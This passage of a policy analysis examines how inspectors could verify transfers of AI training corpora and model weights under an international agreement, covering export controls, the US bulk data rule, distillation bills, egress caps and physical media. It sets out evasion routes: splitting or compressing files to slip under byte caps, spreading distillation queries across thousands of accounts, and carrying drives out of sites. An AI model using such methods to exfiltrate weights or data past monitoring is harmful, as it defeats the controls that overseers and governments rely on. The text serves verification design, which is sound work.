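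The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to August 24. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The office asked these companies how they comply with copyright rules and told them to provide the missing summaries. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a company's model directly, which would show what the model can do but not which files the company keeps.

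## Checking whether a dataset has been transferred

No inspector can prove that a corpus has no second copy, so an agreement might regulate transfers. It could ban exports to a named country, require notice of transfers above a certain size, or cap the number of bytes that leave a declared site, and each rule needs different evidence.

| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Simple way around it |
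|---|---|---|
| No export to a named country | What the file contains and where the people who can open it are | Send it through a third country |
| Notice of transfers above a size | Every transfer between the same parties, added up in one unit | Split the file or compress it |
| Cap on bytes leaving a declared site | The total on every outgoing line, and whatever people carry out | Carry it out, or send it from another place |

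Checking compliance with an export ban requires the most knowledge. Suppose an engineer uploads a corpus to a cloud server in a second country, and a colleague in a third country opens it on that server. The network operator at home sees only encrypted traffic to the second country, and that traffic may be legal.

Under a notice rule, the parties would have to count tokens rather than bytes, because a trillion tokens can be stored in a 4 TB file or a 200 GB one. They would also have to add up transfers over a period, or a sender facing a threshold of 100 billion tokens could send a trillion in eleven parts without giving notice. Inspectors could compare the sender's reports with the recipient's, but this would catch only mistakes and one-sided cheating, because two parties who agreed to hide a transfer would both leave it out.

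Checking a cap on outgoing data requires only a meter on each outgoing line, and the meter works equally well on encrypted traffic. Baker and colleagues propose mutually vetted devices that would intercept data passing between AI chips. A device that only counts bytes at the edge of a site should be easier to build and would expose less confidential information. The parties would still need an exception for companies that copy data between their own sites, and both ends of each such link would have to be declared.

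### Export controls on digital files

Governments have long experience with the first kind of rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, also covers technology, which it defines as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The group has no inspectors, and each member enforces the controls under its own law. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, sending a controlled file electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them there, counts as an export.

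Very little of a typical generated corpus would qualify as controlled technology, since a rewritten web page about algebra doesn't help anyone build a listed product. Governments could add corpora to their control lists, but they would still have to detect transfers. In a 2018 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta found that European authorities interpreted export control rules differently, especially for cloud storage, and that enforcement was hard because nothing physical passes a customs post. Authorities depend heavily on companies' compliance systems and on audits of their records.

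US rules give officials even less reason to watch network traffic. Since 2016, the Commerce Department has not counted sending, carrying or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the holder encrypts it end to end to a set standard and doesn't intentionally store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Giving the key to someone who isn't allowed to have the technology can still be a violation. The exception is sensible for companies whose ordinary files pass through foreign servers, but it means that even a complete record of encrypted traffic would not prove a violation. Investigators would have to find out who received the key.

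The rules also exclude published information, meaning information that the public can obtain and pass on freely. The same exclusion shaped a January 2025 rule on model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. That rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) believed no existing model met the criteria. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A similar control on corpora would need the same exemptions, since NVIDIA has already published trillions of generated tokens.

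### How investigators learned of illegal transfers

The best-documented case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he pasted text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal cloud account over about a year. In December 2023, Google questioned him about a later upload. It searched its old network logs, which had held evidence of the earlier uploads for months, only after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup.

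In two other cases, the companies reported themselves. Honeywell disclosed that it had sent controlled engineering drawings to suppliers in China and elsewhere, and settled with the State Department for $13 million in 2021. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million in 2024 over violations that included its employees in China downloading controlled files. In 2006, J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, took files about his drone research to China on a laptop after the university's export control officer had warned him that the research was restricted. A jury convicted him in 2008.

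The evidence in these four cases came from colleagues, company records and voluntary disclosure. As far as the public record shows, none of them began with an official spotting a suspicious transfer at a border. Companies disclose violations partly because US agencies reduce penalties for those that do. A government hiding its own corpus would have no such incentive, and it could withhold the network logs.

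### A rule that counts people

The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, is the closest existing model for a transfer rule based on size. It bans or restricts deals that would give access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them. Its size thresholds apply to the total over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid them by splitting a sale into parts.

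| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names and other basic identifiers, linked together | 100,000 people |

Unlike the export rules, this rule applies even if the seller has encrypted or anonymized the data. Its thresholds have almost nothing to do with file size. A file with a 200-byte health note on each of 10,001 people takes up only 2 MB but is over the limit, while 4 TB of rewritten encyclopedia pages would usually be outside the rule. Logs of customer conversations, and a corpus built from them, could be covered because users reveal so much about themselves.

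One of the rule's official examples concerns a chatbot trained on Americans' health records. Selling a restricted foreign customer access to the chatbot counts as selling the data if the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records when prompted. American regulators therefore already treat access to a model as a possible transfer of a dataset, but only when the output repeats personal data.

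The rule's approach to resale would also suit corpora. A company that sells covered data to any other foreign buyer must forbid that buyer by contract to pass it on to the listed countries. The company must also report known or suspected breaches within 14 days and keep records for ten years. An agreement could impose the same duties on anyone who sells more than a set number of generated tokens. However, auditors would struggle to count the generated tokens in an unlabelled mixture, whereas they can usually count the people in a database by name or number.

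### US measures on distillation in 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had not passed a law against exporting generated text or against distillation itself. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is legal and widespread. It also quotes a July post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatening Chinese firms with sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US exports, if their distillation amounted to theft. The White House had issued a memorandum on distillation on April 23. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the memorandum needs to be supplemented with specific accountability mechanisms and with policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

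The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 8283, is the House bill that has advanced furthest. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model, by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that prohibit such use. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and officials would consider them for the Entity List and could freeze their US assets. The bill has no size threshold and doesn't cover text from open models or text that a customer obtains within the terms of service.

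The most useful part for an inspector is the list of evidence from which officials could infer the purpose of a customer's queries:

- the volume, structure and timing of the queries
- a concentration on particular capabilities
- coordinated use of several accounts
- a match between the queries and the development schedule of another model

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

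*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes experts' objections to a US bill against AI model theft. They argue that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary and change often. The list of attackers might also rest on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification, so the critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This problem would be worse in an international agreement, since the companies with the best evidence are the accused party's competitors.

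The U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is a Senate bill that went to the Senate Banking Committee on August 5. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes a similar sequence of a public list followed by export controls and financial sanctions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated parts of the BLADE Act as possible additions to the annual defense bill. But according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, which doesn't mention the BLADE Act, the only measures congressional leaders had cleared by December 4 were three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*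 covers a milder House proposal from October for voluntary standards on detecting distillation.

The only new restriction already in force concerns computing power. Since November 19, BIS has required a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," or about 760 H100 chips. This reverses BIS's earlier view, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that a computing service is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." Some operators already providing such services must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

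The threshold is based on the chips' performance, not their output. A data center just below it could generate a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model in about seven weeks, and the customer could download them. The rule could still make a trip like the one to Malaysia less useful, because fewer chips would be available to rent there.

### Capping the bytes that leave a site

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a site, whatever the files contain. If the cap is 10 GB, no more than 10 GB can be lost over the network, however well the sender disguises it. AI companies already use this idea to protect model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting outbound traffic from the secure systems that hold its most capable models' weights. The weights are so large that stealing them would require unusual bandwidth, which security systems could detect and block.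 Anthropic called the controls preliminary and said it hoped to eventually set limits low enough that a thief would be very unlikely to finish before being caught.

The method relies on the secret being large and hard to shrink. The table shows how long it would take to move different files out of a site that doesn't serve customers, under caps of 10 GB and 1 GB a day.

| What leaves the site | Size | Days at 10 GB a day | Days at 1 GB a day |
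|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion tokens, plain text | 4 TB | 400 | 4,000 |
| The same with ordinary compression at a very high setting | 0.4 to 1 TB | 40 to 100 | 400 to 1,000 |
| The same compressed with a language model | 200 GB | 20 | 200 |
| 150 billion tokens compressed with a language model | 30 GB | 3 | 30 |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | 100 | 1,000 |
| The same weights at half a byte each | 500 GB | 50 | 500 |
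| A trillion tokens with 64 stored logits each | 256 TB | 25,600 | 256,000 |

As plain text, the corpus takes four times as long to transfer out as the weights, but compressed with a language model it takes a fifth as long. Keeping the weights inside for a year would require a cap of 2.7 GB a day, or 1.4 GB if the thief accepted half-byte weights. Keeping a compressed trillion-token corpus inside for a year would require a cap of 0.55 GB a day. The cap would have to be 82 MB a day for a compressed corpus of 150 billion tokens, which might be enough to train a model at the draft treaty's ceiling.

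A cap also protects weights better than it protects a corpus, because an incomplete weights file is useless, while ten of the 20 days would be enough to transfer 500 billion usable tokens. Lossy rewriting like that tested by Rinberg and colleagues might halve the time again, though it is unknown how much of its value for training the text would lose.

Compressing a trillion tokens to 200 GB would take tens or hundreds of thousands of chip-hours inside the site, which compute accounting might reveal. Ordinary compression needs no AI chips and would still get the corpus out within 100 days. A line running at exactly its limit for weeks might look suspicious, but a sender could use a tenth of the allowance and finish the 200 GB in 200 days.

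A cap on the number of bytes transferred doesn't work for text that the recipient can regenerate. At 10 GB a day, someone could transfer the full recipe for FinePhrase, which is less than 10 GB, in a day, while 256 TB of stored logits would take 70 years. But a recipient with the text and the teacher's weights could recompute the logits, so a cap on logits matters only while those weights stay secret.

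### When the product is text

A commercial AI service sends generated text to customers, so any cap on its outbound data has to be high enough to let that text through. OpenAI's developer service probably generates around 0.9 trillion tokens a day, or 3.5 TB. Under a cap at that level, someone could transfer a trillion tokens in 28 hours, and the transfer would look like ordinary traffic.

Rinberg and colleagues' compression methods could allow a much lower cap. The sender first tries ten yes/no answers, then a shortened rewrite if the result isn't good enough, and finally lossless compression. Even lossless compression alone would shrink the service's 3.5 TB a day to about 175 GB. Sending a 1 TB weights file would then use the whole service's allowance for nearly six days, compared with seven hours under the higher cap.

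Compressing legitimate traffic and lowering the transfer cap to match would not slow the transfer of a corpus. The corpus compresses by the same factor, so a trillion tokens would still take 28 hours. Most customers also couldn't unpack the compressed text.

Inspectors could rerun a sample of the service's output to confirm that the declared model wrote it. This would make it much harder to hide weights inside apparently normal answers, but a model-generated corpus would still pass because it consists of genuine output.

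Customer checks are more promising because they look at who receives the text. Collecting a trillion tokens over a year would take 2.7 billion tokens a day, or about 0.3% of the service's output. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $10 million, and one customer spending that much would be easy to find in the billing records. But if the purchases were spread over 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to three Chinese developers, each account would receive only about 114,000 tokens a day, roughly one long agent session.

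Real cases already involve large volumes of data. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, these exchanges would contain 400 billion tokens, about as many as the whole REWIRE corpus. They would take up 80 GB if compressed with a language model.

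Verified identities and payment records would help investigators connect accounts, and the list of evidence in H.R. 8283 is a reasonable start for recognizing what those accounts are doing. Some corpora would stand out, such as FinePhrase, which came from applying four prompts to hundreds of millions of web pages, a pattern no ordinary group of users would produce. A company that resells the model inside its own product would be harder to check because its heavy and varied traffic could hide a collection effort, so inspectors would also need records of its customers.

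There is some evidence that providers can make collection harder. The Business Times cites an unnamed person familiar with Z.AI's plans who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes protecting the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attacks that tried to recover this reasoning succeeded on average 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies' efforts against misuse in general have had mixed success, and that companies must weigh preventing misuse against keeping access easy.

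These safeguards depend on the provider wanting to stop the transfer, but under an international agreement the provider might be the one cheating. A state could have its leading developer sell a trillion tokens to a front company abroad, with a contract, a price and a verified customer. The developer's records would be of little use unless inspectors could check them against the buyer's accounts and the bank payments, and ask what the buyer had done with the text. Inspectors would at least have a named buyer to question, which they wouldn't have if the data had been copied secretly.

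The agreement could also require notice when any customer, together with its affiliates, buys more than 100 billion tokens in a year. This would cover many legitimate businesses, particularly those that sell coding tools. Inspectors would learn where large amounts of text had gone, but not whether anyone was training on it.

### What the meter misses

Network monitoring would miss a corpus carried out on physical media. A 4 TB corpus would take 400 days to send at 10 GB a day, but it fits on two memory cards. Guards could search people leaving a declared site and ban personal devices, as they do in many secure buildings. They would also have to control equipment that leaves for ordinary reasons, such as failed drives. A site with 10,000 hard drives and a 1.5% annual failure rate would replace about three a week, and each could hold several corpora. Operators could close this loophole by destroying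 failed drives on site while inspectors watch, or by erasing them there if they still work.

Searches would cost far more at a commercial site than at a closed one and would protect less. Customers already hold the text the service has sent them, on computers that no inspector has listed. The same is true of corpora that predate the cap. A cap is therefore best suited to text that a site generates after the agreement starts and has no reason to sell, such as the reasoning traces of an unreleased model.
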